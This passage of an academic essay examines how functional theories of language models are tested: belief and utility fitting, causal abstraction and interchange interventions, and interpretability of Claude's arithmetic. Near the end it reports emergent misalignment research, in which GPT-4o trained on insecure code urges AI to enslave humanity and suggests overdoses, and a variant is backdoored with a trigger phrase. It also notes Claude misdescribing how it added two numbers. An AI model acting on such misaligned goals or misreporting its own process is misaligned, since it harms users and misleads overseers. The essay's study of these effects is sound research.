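Next-word prediction is only part of a modern model's training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained to solve problems by writing out a chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The preview version did much better than the earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

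OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but told them how many tokens it had used, so McCoy and colleagues could use these counts much as psychologists use response times. In all four tasks where they varied how likely the answer was, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. The counts also differed between tasks on which o1 was almost equally accurate. It was right 100 per cent of the time when it joined the first letters of a list of words and 99.9 per cent of the time when it joined the second letters, but the second task, which is much rarer, took far more tokens. This difference is an incidental effect, like the delays that distinguished Cummins's multipliers.

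McCoy and colleagues suggested two possible sources of the bias. A model might make more mistakes when it writes unlikely text, including the text of its own reasoning. Or it might compare several lines of reasoning and favour one that leads to a plausible answer. Either would fit the results, and knowing the training task doesn't help us choose between them.

More recent evidence concerns uncommon shifts more than unlikely sentences. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for writing better instructions for a model. On the cipher task, the method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the new instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, some of the earlier failures with rare shifts were not due to a lack of ability. With a shift of 10, though, Meta's Llama 3.1 improved but GPT-4o got worse.

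All these systems are now old, so their scores don't show how well a current model decodes ciphers. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for a model than likely ones. If a model gets every answer right, its accuracy isn't evidence for or against this claim, but the number of tokens it uses still might be.

Researchers can also use the same cipher to look for a lasting bias in a model. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which the "messages" are random letters. No shift turns random letters into sense, so the message gives no reason to prefer any of the 26 possible shifts (counting a shift of 0). If a model keeps answering 13, the cause must be in the model or in the wording of the question. A theorist could then postulate a lasting bias towards 13 and use it to predict mistakes with real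 messages, which would be a small phase-one theory.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a more ambitious theory of this kind. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one area, the model judged from a patient's details whether the patient might have chronic kidney disease. In another, it judged from the record of a game of Werewolf whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social-science experiment would score higher. They asked 16 separate questions about every case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

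Smolin and Wilder's hypothesis is that a single number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assume that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where p is the chance that the model answers yes, and α and β are constants that they estimate for each question. Suppose α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the question whether to test the patient. A model with a belief of 0.25 would then be equally likely to say yes or no. With a belief of 0.2 it would say yes 36 per cent of the time, and with a belief of 0.4, 80 per cent of the time. A larger β would make the change from no to yes sharper.

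For each new case they estimated z from the model's answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, or did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions put a pair of answers in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. These predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers, but less capable models were much harder to predict.

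They then asked for the same decision in different ways. The instructions might tell the model to say yes if the probability is above one third, or tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. These are equivalent, because if a miss is twice as bad, it is better to say yes whenever 2 × probability is greater than 1 − probability, which is when the probability is above one third. A bet at two to one gives the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder fitted their theory to two of these framings and predicted the answers to the third. They also fitted it in two areas and predicted the answers in the remaining one. The predictions were still accurate for the most capable models.

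The formula's simplicity is important because a number can have endlessly many digits. A theorist who could decode z in any way she liked could store all 16 answers in it separately, which would be no better than the "question-answering function" that Fodor dismissed. Smolin and Wilder prevented this by requiring a yes to become steadily more likely as z increases. They also tried replacing z with a pair of numbers and using more flexible curves, but neither made a detectable improvement.

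A model can have a belief in this sense even if its answers seem inconsistent. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a bet that is worth taking at any probability above a third. It may be using too high a threshold for bets. If it accepts such bets whenever its belief is above 70 per cent and refuses them otherwise, its degree of belief still predicts both kinds of answer. Smolin and Wilder found that this sometimes describes the weaker models well.

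According to one school of philosophers, a system has beliefs if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, z is rather like one of MacCorquodale and Meehl's intervening variables. Fodor would have treated a good fit as evidence for an internal state, which might turn out not to exist. Separate processes in the model could instead be responding to the same facts about a patient and so producing answers that one number predicts. As with the two multipliers, we might not be able to tell from the answers whether the model has such a state or only separate processes.

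### Preferences fitted to choices

Researchers have postulated preferences in a similar way. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that stands for how much the model values it. Their formula for the chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

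Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to another, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and every σ² is 0.5. The model should choose each outcome over the one below it about 84 per cent of the time, and the best over the worst about 98 per cent of the time. If it still usually chose each outcome over the one below it, but also usually chose the worst over the best, no set of utilities would fit all its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted larger models' choices better, and took this as a sign that coherent preferences emerge as models grow.

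One reason for doubt is that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. If experimenters swap the order and average the results, a model that always chooses the first option will seem to value both outcomes equally. The model may indeed be indifferent, since people who don't care often take the first thing on offer. But it might just have a habit of choosing the first option, and no attitude to the outcomes. A stronger test would check whether the utilities predict what a model does when it isn't asked to compare outcomes, just as Smolin and Wilder used answers about probability to predict decisions.

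### Marr's levels

We now have accounts of training tasks, of postulated states and of mechanisms, and it isn't obvious how they fit together. Ku and colleagues propose to sort them with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for studying information processing in general. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) had made a similar proposal, which they explained with the example of a cash register. The scheme also fits the networks that learned to add:

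| Marr's level | What it is about | Cash register | Adding networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem and its ideal solution | Addition | Addition that restarts from zero at 59 |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps | Decimal digits, with carrying | The Clock or the Pizza |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps | Gears or chips | Units and weights |

McCoy and colleagues' argument from the training task belongs to the computational level. A phase-one theory is closest to the algorithmic level, since it describes states and what they lead to, but not the parts that have them. Smolin and Wilder's theory also fits there, but only loosely, because it doesn't give the steps by which a model gets from a patient's details to z. Fodor's phase one had no clear place for the computational level. Egan's example of the visual system, which works out shapes correctly because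 most objects are rigid, showed why one might want to include that level.

Work at the computational level often compares a system with an ideal. If A is any event, the probabilities of A and of not-A should add up to 1. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events broke such rules in systematic ways, much as people's do. When researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, GPT-4's answers varied most for events it gave middling probabilities and least for those it gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Smolin and Wilder's theory predicts this pattern. It assumes that a stated probability varies around z with a variance of z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), where φ is a constant. This variance is largest when z is 0.5. But random variation around a coherent set of beliefs should average out, so it doesn't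 explain why the answers break the rules in a consistent direction. Ku and colleagues suggest using departures from the ideal to identify what needs explaining at the other levels.

He and colleagues use deception as an example. At the computational level, we would have to decide what counts as lying for a language model and which aspects of its input and internal states determine whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, we would ask how the model represents what is true and how that combines with a representation of an intention to deceive. At the implementation level, we would look for the parts of the network that do this. He and colleagues thought interpretability research had mostly worked on implementation and neglected the computational level. Like Fodor, they held that findings at one level limit what can be true at another.

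The bottom level is harder to locate in a network than in a cash register. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that we already understand the computer chips a model runs on and the multiplications its software performs, but its abilities keep surprising us. Engineers know everything about the chips, but this gives them no phase-two account of a belief. For that, they would need to know which patterns among the numbers have the belief's causes and effects, and these patterns are themselves quite abstract. This is again Kalke's point that what counts as structure depends on what we are trying to explain.

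### Centaur

A network that responds as people do may not work as people do. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on over ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to train it, and the researchers considered it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

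Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that Centaur's success is unsurprising because its makers trained it to match human responses. In their view, explaining its output by the theories that explain human output is a fallacy, like explaining an aeroplane's flight by the way a bird's wings work.

They support this with a well-known experiment, the two-step task. A person chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other option's, and the second stage may produce a reward. Suppose someone wins after an unusual transition. She will choose the same option again if she simply repeats what worked, but she will switch if she plans ahead, because the other option is more likely to lead to the stage where she won. Da Pelo and colleagues report that other language models, which had no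 special training on the task and could only look up information about its structure, fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and that some of the differences were not statistically significant. They also found that models without Centaur's extra training could closely match patterns of human brain activity.

These results show that a good fit on this task is weak evidence about the process behind it. They don't prove that Centaur works differently from people. A difference can be real without being statistically significant, and the other models might share some processes with Centaur, or even with people. Binz and colleagues could answer that Centaur also predicted behaviour in some experiments that differed from its training data, which a record of past responses couldn't do. This rules out the crudest alternatives, but many others remain.

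Da Pelo and colleagues blame the mistake on functionalism, by which they mean here the radical view that matching inputs and outputs is enough. Fodor's functionalism was stricter. By his standard, a good fit shows at most that Centaur and a person are weakly equivalent. Nobody has shown that they go through the same functional states.

Another problem with treating Centaur as a theory of the mind is that it predicts choices with billions of numbers that nobody can read as an account of how people choose. Marshall's couple, who produced a language learner by having a child, were in a similar position. Psychologists might still learn something from Centaur by experimenting on it or looking inside, but they would be studying it as a second subject alongside people.

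### Does a list of successes explain an ability?

In an older dispute about neural networks, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". If the mind builds thoughts out of symbols, this is explained, because whatever lets it combine the symbols in one order also lets it combine them in the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no such reason to expect the two abilities to go together in a neural network.

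Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a tiny language that has two names, a and b, one verb, R, and four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to handle this language may be to store a list of all four sentences. The list produces perfect behaviour, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four, since a list of three would be just as easy to store. A theory with two names, a verb and a rule for combining them does explain this.

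Their main target is an experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), who trained a network on many small artificial languages. In these languages, some nonsense words stood for coloured discs and others for operations. In one language, "fep" might stand for a disc of a certain colour and "blicket" for repeating the disc before it three times. The network saw one of the colour words only on its own and then had to use it with an operation. It did well, and Lake and Baroni concluded that their training method met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

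Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that showing that a network behaves well does not explain its behaviour. They also found that the network performed less well than it had seemed to. It had trouble with rules even slightly different from those in its training, and it was unsystematic on many problems of a kind it had practised. These failures bear on whether the network behaves as people do, but the objection about explanation would hold even if the network never made a mistake.

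Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take the opposite side, arguing that networks now combine ideas about as well as people when we judge both by the same standards. Language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences from GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. People are also less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and their existing beliefs affect their judgements of logic. Griffiths and colleagues admit that gaps remain, and that changes as small as a misspelling can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

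They use Marr's levels to suggest a compromise. On their view, symbols and rules describe the problem that people and networks both have to solve, while networks give an increasingly good account of how people approximate the solution. This would explain why a network trained on language tends to behave systematically, much as the nutcracker's way of life explains its memory. But Goodale and Mascarenhas want a feature of the system that makes the abilities go together, and the compromise doesn't supply one. They concede in a footnote that a symbolic system could also have gaps if someone added a special rule to create them, so symbols don't strictly guarantee systematic abilities either. However, such a gap would need its own explanation, whereas a network without symbols needs an explanation for why it has no gaps.

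A phase-one theorist would have to postulate something like a state for "Mary" that plays the same part in both sentences. Behaviour can give some evidence for such a state. For example, if teaching a network a new fact about Mary changed its answers about every sentence that mentions her, a list of separate sentences would be a poor explanation of that change.

### Subjects that anyone can copy

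Researchers can copy a network as often as necessary, which they can't do with an animal. Copies help because someone with only one of Moore's boxes with red and green buttons might never find out its state. Smolin and Wilder's design depends on copying. They could ask a model 16 questions about the same patient without letting it see its earlier answers, whereas a person would remember what they had said and might try to be consistent.

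Copying also raises the question of what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then made copies that started from the same reasoning, and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that beliefs changed noticeably as the reasoning went on. So for some purposes it is better to attribute a belief to a model at a certain point in a conversation than to the model in general. A bias that shows up in every conversation is better attributed to the model in general.

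Researchers can also train a network again on different text, whereas psychologists can't raise a person twice. To check whether a shift of 12 is harder than a shift of 13 because it is rarer, they could train two networks on text that differs only in how often each shift appears. Retraining requires care, because training on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour on very different tasks, as in cases of "emergent misalignment".

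However, language models learn from what people have written, including descriptions of the states researchers want to find. A model that writes that it is afraid may be continuing the text as a frightened person would. A similar problem arises when models take psychological tests. In the false-belief test, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave the room. Somebody else then moves it, and the experimenter asks where the first person will look. A four-year-old won't have read about the test, so one who points to the original place seems to understand that the person has a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 did as well as people on established tests of this type, but that its training text had probably included them.

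Changing a test can help explain a model's answers. In one false-belief test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had fooled her. This suggests that it was responding to a familiar story. But later researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared when they spelled out that a person can see through a transparent bag. The models may have had trouble with what transparency implies rather than with what people believe. In another study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

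## How is a functional account of a network tested against its internals?

Smolin and Wilder think that a language model's sixteen answers about a patient all depend on a single number. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for that number in its activations, change it, and see whether all sixteen answers change as the theory predicts. In Fodor's terms, they are testing whether the network is a realisation of the phase-one theory.

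Such access alone may not be enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that many authors, including Fodor, expected that even perfect access to a brain would leave us far from explaining thought. One of the works they cite tested this expectation on a computer chip.

### A chip in place of a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers. The simulation gave them the complete wiring of the chip's 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, and the state of each one at every moment. They studied the chip as it ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

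In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference. Disabling some of the others stopped one game but not the other two. We know how this chip works, and no transistor in it is specific to Donkey Kong. Each does a small job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that job done. A neuroscientist with the same results from a brain might wrongly conclude that she had found the Donkey Kong neurons. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although none of them had the job of representing brightness.

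This supports Fodor's view that an account of the circuitry alone isn't enough. The data were complete, yet the analyses didn't reveal the chip's adders, its registers or the way it carries out instructions. An engineer who suspects that a group of transistors is an adder could check by tracing the connections, but she would start with an idea of what an adder does.

### Copying a value from one run to another

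Disabling a part of a network shows only whether the part matters. A researcher with a hypothesis about what value the part holds can run a more informative test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first and then adds z to the result, as a person might.

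They first write the hypothesis as a high-level model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each:

S = x + y

output = S + z

Next they need a mapping, which specifies where S is in the network and which activations stand for which values of S. Suppose they choose L, a group of units in the middle of the network. To perform an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at L. They then run it on another input, the base, replace the activations at L with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result as the output for the base when the chosen variables have the values they would have had for the source.

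If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the network outputs 6 for the base without intervention. In the high-level model, copying S from the source sets S to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis and the mapping are right, overwriting L should also change the network's output from 6 to 12.

It would be a mistake to stop there, because the output would also be 12 if L held y + z or x + z. Each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so copying any two of them adds 6. A source such as (4, 6, 1) separates the possibilities:

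| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 8 |
| x + z | 12 | 7 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, which a computer can check for a small network. If every pair matches, and the same is true of the place where the network stores z, then the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that any change to a variable in the model has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

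### What a pass and a failure mean

If the network passes, L holds something that x and y determine and that later layers add to z. So L has the causes and effects of S, which is what Fodor required of a realisation. This is better evidence than the result of a probe, a small program trained to read a value off the activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. Similarly, an observer might infer from warm wires that someone had just pressed the bell box's button, although the warmth has no effect on the bell.

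Passing the test doesn't establish whether L holds the sum or the separate numbers. Suppose L holds the 4 and the 5 separately, and the network adds them only later. Copying both would still change the output to 12. The high-level model would be accurate but incomplete, like the two-state table for a box that has four states. To check whether the network has already added the numbers, a researcher can try to copy the 4 without the 5. If she succeeds, L still contains the separate numbers.

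A causal abstraction can also explain a difference in behaviour. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were complicated, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Both networks got over 99 per cent of their training examples right, but on new examples the network based on Google's BERT scored 88 per cent and the other scored 46. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based network partly followed the logical steps that make the answers correct, but revealed no sign of those steps in the other network. This gives a reason why only the BERT-based network's success carried over to new sentences.

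Failures are harder to interpret. The network may not add the first two numbers first, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong units. S may also be spread over units that hold other things. Suppose two units have activations u and v, and the network stores S as u + v and something unrelated as u − v. For the base, u is 2 and v is 1, so S is 3. For the source, u is 4 and v is 5, so S is 9. Copying either unit alone from the source to the base would give the wrong value for both quantities. To copy only S, we need u + v to be 9, as in the source, and u − v to be 1, as in the base. This requires u = 5 and v = 4, which neither run produced.

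A method called distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the space of activations, as we might turn a map until a diagonal road runs straight up the page, and adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers then report the share of new swaps that have the predicted effects.

### Three numbers in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on the twelve-layer small version of GPT-2 after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without mistakes. Up to the fourth layer they could copy each number separately, so the model had not yet merged them. At layer 11 they could copy only the total. In between, the hypothesis that the model adds x and y first fitted better than the other two orders,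 probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it has access to x but not z when it processes y. Even this hypothesis predicted only some of the swaps correctly.

A partial fit is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account is mostly right or could be completely misleading if 70 per cent of swaps work. They suggest that the network treats different inputs differently, and they combine several high-level models, using each for the inputs it fits. On a task with 64 true-or-false expressions, single models fitted at most about half of the expressions perfectly, while one combination fitted 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

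The researchers point out that a high-level model with no steps between the three numbers and their total always passes the test, but is as uninformative as Fodor's "question-answering function". The combined models are more informative, but the researchers assigned inputs to them after seeing which swaps worked, so the good fit is less impressive than if they had chosen the groups beforehand.

### More than one explanation can pass

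Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried to find every explanation that current standards would accept for a tiny network. The network computes "exclusive or": it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build this out of simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, and then whether only the second is.

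The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when the rest is missing. They found 85, and could interpret each circuit's units as logical steps in 536 ways on average. They then took two algorithms and searched for mappings of each onto the network that pass the interchange test perfectly. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

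Widening the networks' hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each function.

Some of this surplus may be harmless. If a house has two boilers and either can heat it alone, both pass Méloux and colleagues' test for circuits. A stricter test would also remove a circuit and check whether the rest of the network can still do the task. Exclusive or is also a very small task with only four possible inputs, so apart from random noise there are 16 pairs of inputs to test, compared with a million for the three-number adder.

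Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

An explanation of a network may not have to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions, and an explanation that lets us predict and control a network might be good enough. If we want a single explanation, choosing the simplest won't be enough, because in experiments that criterion didn't narrow the candidates to one.

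Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a unique explanation to find. They say a network that has learned to generalise contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. They distinguish an account that only produces the same outputs as the network from one whose steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. This is close to Fodor's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. But the interchange test was supposed to check the steps, and 159 mappings passed it, so even if only one explanation is right, researchers still need a way to recognise it.

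### A mapping that fits anything

A more general problem is that the mapping can itself perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow mappings of any complexity, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some pattern of activations at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

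The three-number adder shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that the network adds y and z first, although it doesn't. Every input leaves its own pattern at L, so she can write a codebook that lists x and y + z for each pattern. To "copy" y + z from the source (4, 6, 1) to the base (1, 2, 3), she looks up both patterns and finds that y + z is 7 in the source and x is 1 in the base. She then inserts a pattern that makes the network output 8. Her prediction always comes true, but only because the codebook does the addition.

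Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana", to test the hypothesis that a language model keeps track of which person is giving and then names the other. With a flexible mapping, 100 per cent of the swaps worked even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The mapping also worked well in small models that had finished training but still couldn't do the task.

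This happens less easily if researchers allow only rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, rotations came close to a perfect score only after training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress. But nobody has shown that networks store everything in a form that a rotation can find, and there is evidence that some small networks don't. Simple mappings may therefore miss something real, while flexible ones may find something that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks, and advise deciding case by case.

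### Which mappings should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. They are willing to accept that conclusion. If a mapping lets us control a network in terms of an algorithm, they think we can say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much.

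Their reason is that we usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training, and rarely want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A mapping helps only if it picks out states that the system itself uses in these new cases.

For example, suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if neither pair does. If she judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. Similarly, if researchers have found the state that a network uses for "these two are the same", a pair of matching arrows should produce that state too. A codebook compiled from faces could not predict this, because it would have no entry for arrows.

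The results of Sutter and colleagues fit this proposal well. When they tested their flexible mapping on sentences with new names, it failed on most of the swaps. They also concluded that generalisation should matter when we judge a mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which researchers used simple linear mappings to locate variables, which then helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, such as a question about a price in an unfamiliar currency. Geiger and colleagues don't conclude that only linear mappings are admissible, because the right restriction may differ between brains and networks, and between tasks.

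On this view, researchers can't tell in advance which mappings are admissible; they have to see which ones keep working. This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because Fodor already required a phase-one theory to predict behaviour in new situations, which nobody can check in advance either. Researchers can also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If it scores just as high there, the score is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

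### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Another approach starts with the network and works towards an algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers to various prompts. They replaced parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret and followed how these influenced one another. One prompt asked for the sum of 36 and 59.

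They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer is 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5. The model can therefore find the sum without carrying a 1.

But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, explains that models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but to add in some other way.

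A model's description of its method is one more piece of behaviour, so it may suggest a good hypothesis but can't confirm it. Early psychologists who relied on introspection had a similar problem. The answer 95 doesn't show whether the model used an estimate or carried the 1. Mistakes might, because an estimate that is ten too high would give 105, while forgetting to carry the 1 would give 85. But there are few mistakes to study if the model rarely gets such sums wrong.

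Given the results of Méloux and colleagues, we should ask whether the school method might also pass the tests. To show this, someone would have to find a carried 1 inside Claude and show that copying it from another sum changes the tens digit. Nobody seems to have done so. Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the components Lindsey and colleagues found. The component that handles a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal from its volume number, though nobody had asked for a sum. But Lindsey and colleagues studied a simplified substitute for parts of the model, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

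The method a model uses may also depend on what else it has learned. The small networks that learned only modular addition placed numbers around circles. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which used interchange interventions on Meta's model Llama, reports that Llama handles cyclic concepts, such as the months, by ordinary addition in base 10.

### Are networks mechanisms?

Chris Olah, who led some of the early work of this kind, introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people now use it in several ways. In the strictest sense, it covers only research that makes causal claims about what happens between a network's input and output. This includes interchange interventions but excludes probes and Smolin and Wilder's questions. Others use the name for any study of a network's internals, or for any work by a certain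 community of researchers.

Some philosophers think the name is apt and that we should explain networks as biologists explain cells. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that most work on explaining AI studies a system through separate small questions, such as which parts of a photograph affected one decision, and never shows how the system works as a whole. They recommended that researchers coordinate different methods, as life scientists do, to uncover the system's functional organisation. Marcin Rabiza wrote the same year that researchers should break the network's activity down into simpler operations, find the components that perform them, and then show how the components together produce the behaviour.

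Kästner and Crook focus more on how researchers discover mechanisms and why society needs them to, and Rabiza on what a finished explanation contains. Neither view conflicts with Fodor's. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to find the chip's functional organisation, and Rabiza identifies components by what they do. So mechanisms, on both accounts, already include much of what Fodor put into phase one. Both accounts differ from Weiskopf's view that a functional model can be complete without any matching parts.

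The hardest step in Rabiza's procedure is finding the components. In the example with two units, S was in their sum rather than in either unit. Rabiza allows patterns of activation to count as components, which deals with this case. But Geiger, Harding and Icard describe how, under some complicated mappings, a variable corresponds to an operation that rewrites how parts of the network compute, rather than to a pattern of activation. It would be odd to call such an operation a component of a mechanism. So far, though, they know of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that requires more than a linear mapping.

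## When is a functional account of a network enough to act on?

Developers have to decide whether to release a language model, and how to correct it if it misbehaves, long before anyone has found all its causal variables. They rely mostly on tests of its behaviour and guesses about the states behind that behaviour. A discovery from 2025 shows how useful such guesses can be. Researchers explained it in functional terms, then looked inside the network and found some of the states they had postulated.

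### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others suggested taking large doses of sleeping pills. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that the model had come to act against what its developers and users want.

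They also trained several comparison models. On eight questions that they had picked out, the results were roughly these:

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, ordinary requests | 20% |
| Secure code, ordinary requests | 0% |
| Insecure code, requested for a security class | close to 0% |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 50% |
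| The same model, tested without the phrase | under 0.1% |

The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only about 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of questions, so the 20 per cent figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

The second and fourth rows are the most informative comparison because the code is the same and only the user's request differs. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the model's misaligned answers to other questions; the reason for writing them must also matter. Another comparison model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, accepted them far more often than the insecure-code model did but seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. So a weaker tendency to refuse doesn't by itself explain the insecure-code model's misaligned answers.

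### Which character is speaking?

These results are an effect in Cummins's sense, and one explanation of them postulates a state that determines which character the model plays. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it must be able to continue a text as a doctor, a swindler or a film villain would. Its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. On this hypothesis, someone who hands over flawed code without warning is unlikely to be a helpful assistant, so training on such code shifts the model towards a character who would do that. Such a character would also behave badly in other ways.

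Bayes' rule shows how the request could make such a difference:

odds after n examples = odds before × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Suppose the odds that the speaker is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious speaker is ten times as likely as a helpful one to slip in a flaw. Three flawed examples make the odds about even. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code to show a class, both kinds of speaker would supply it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of examples changes the odds.

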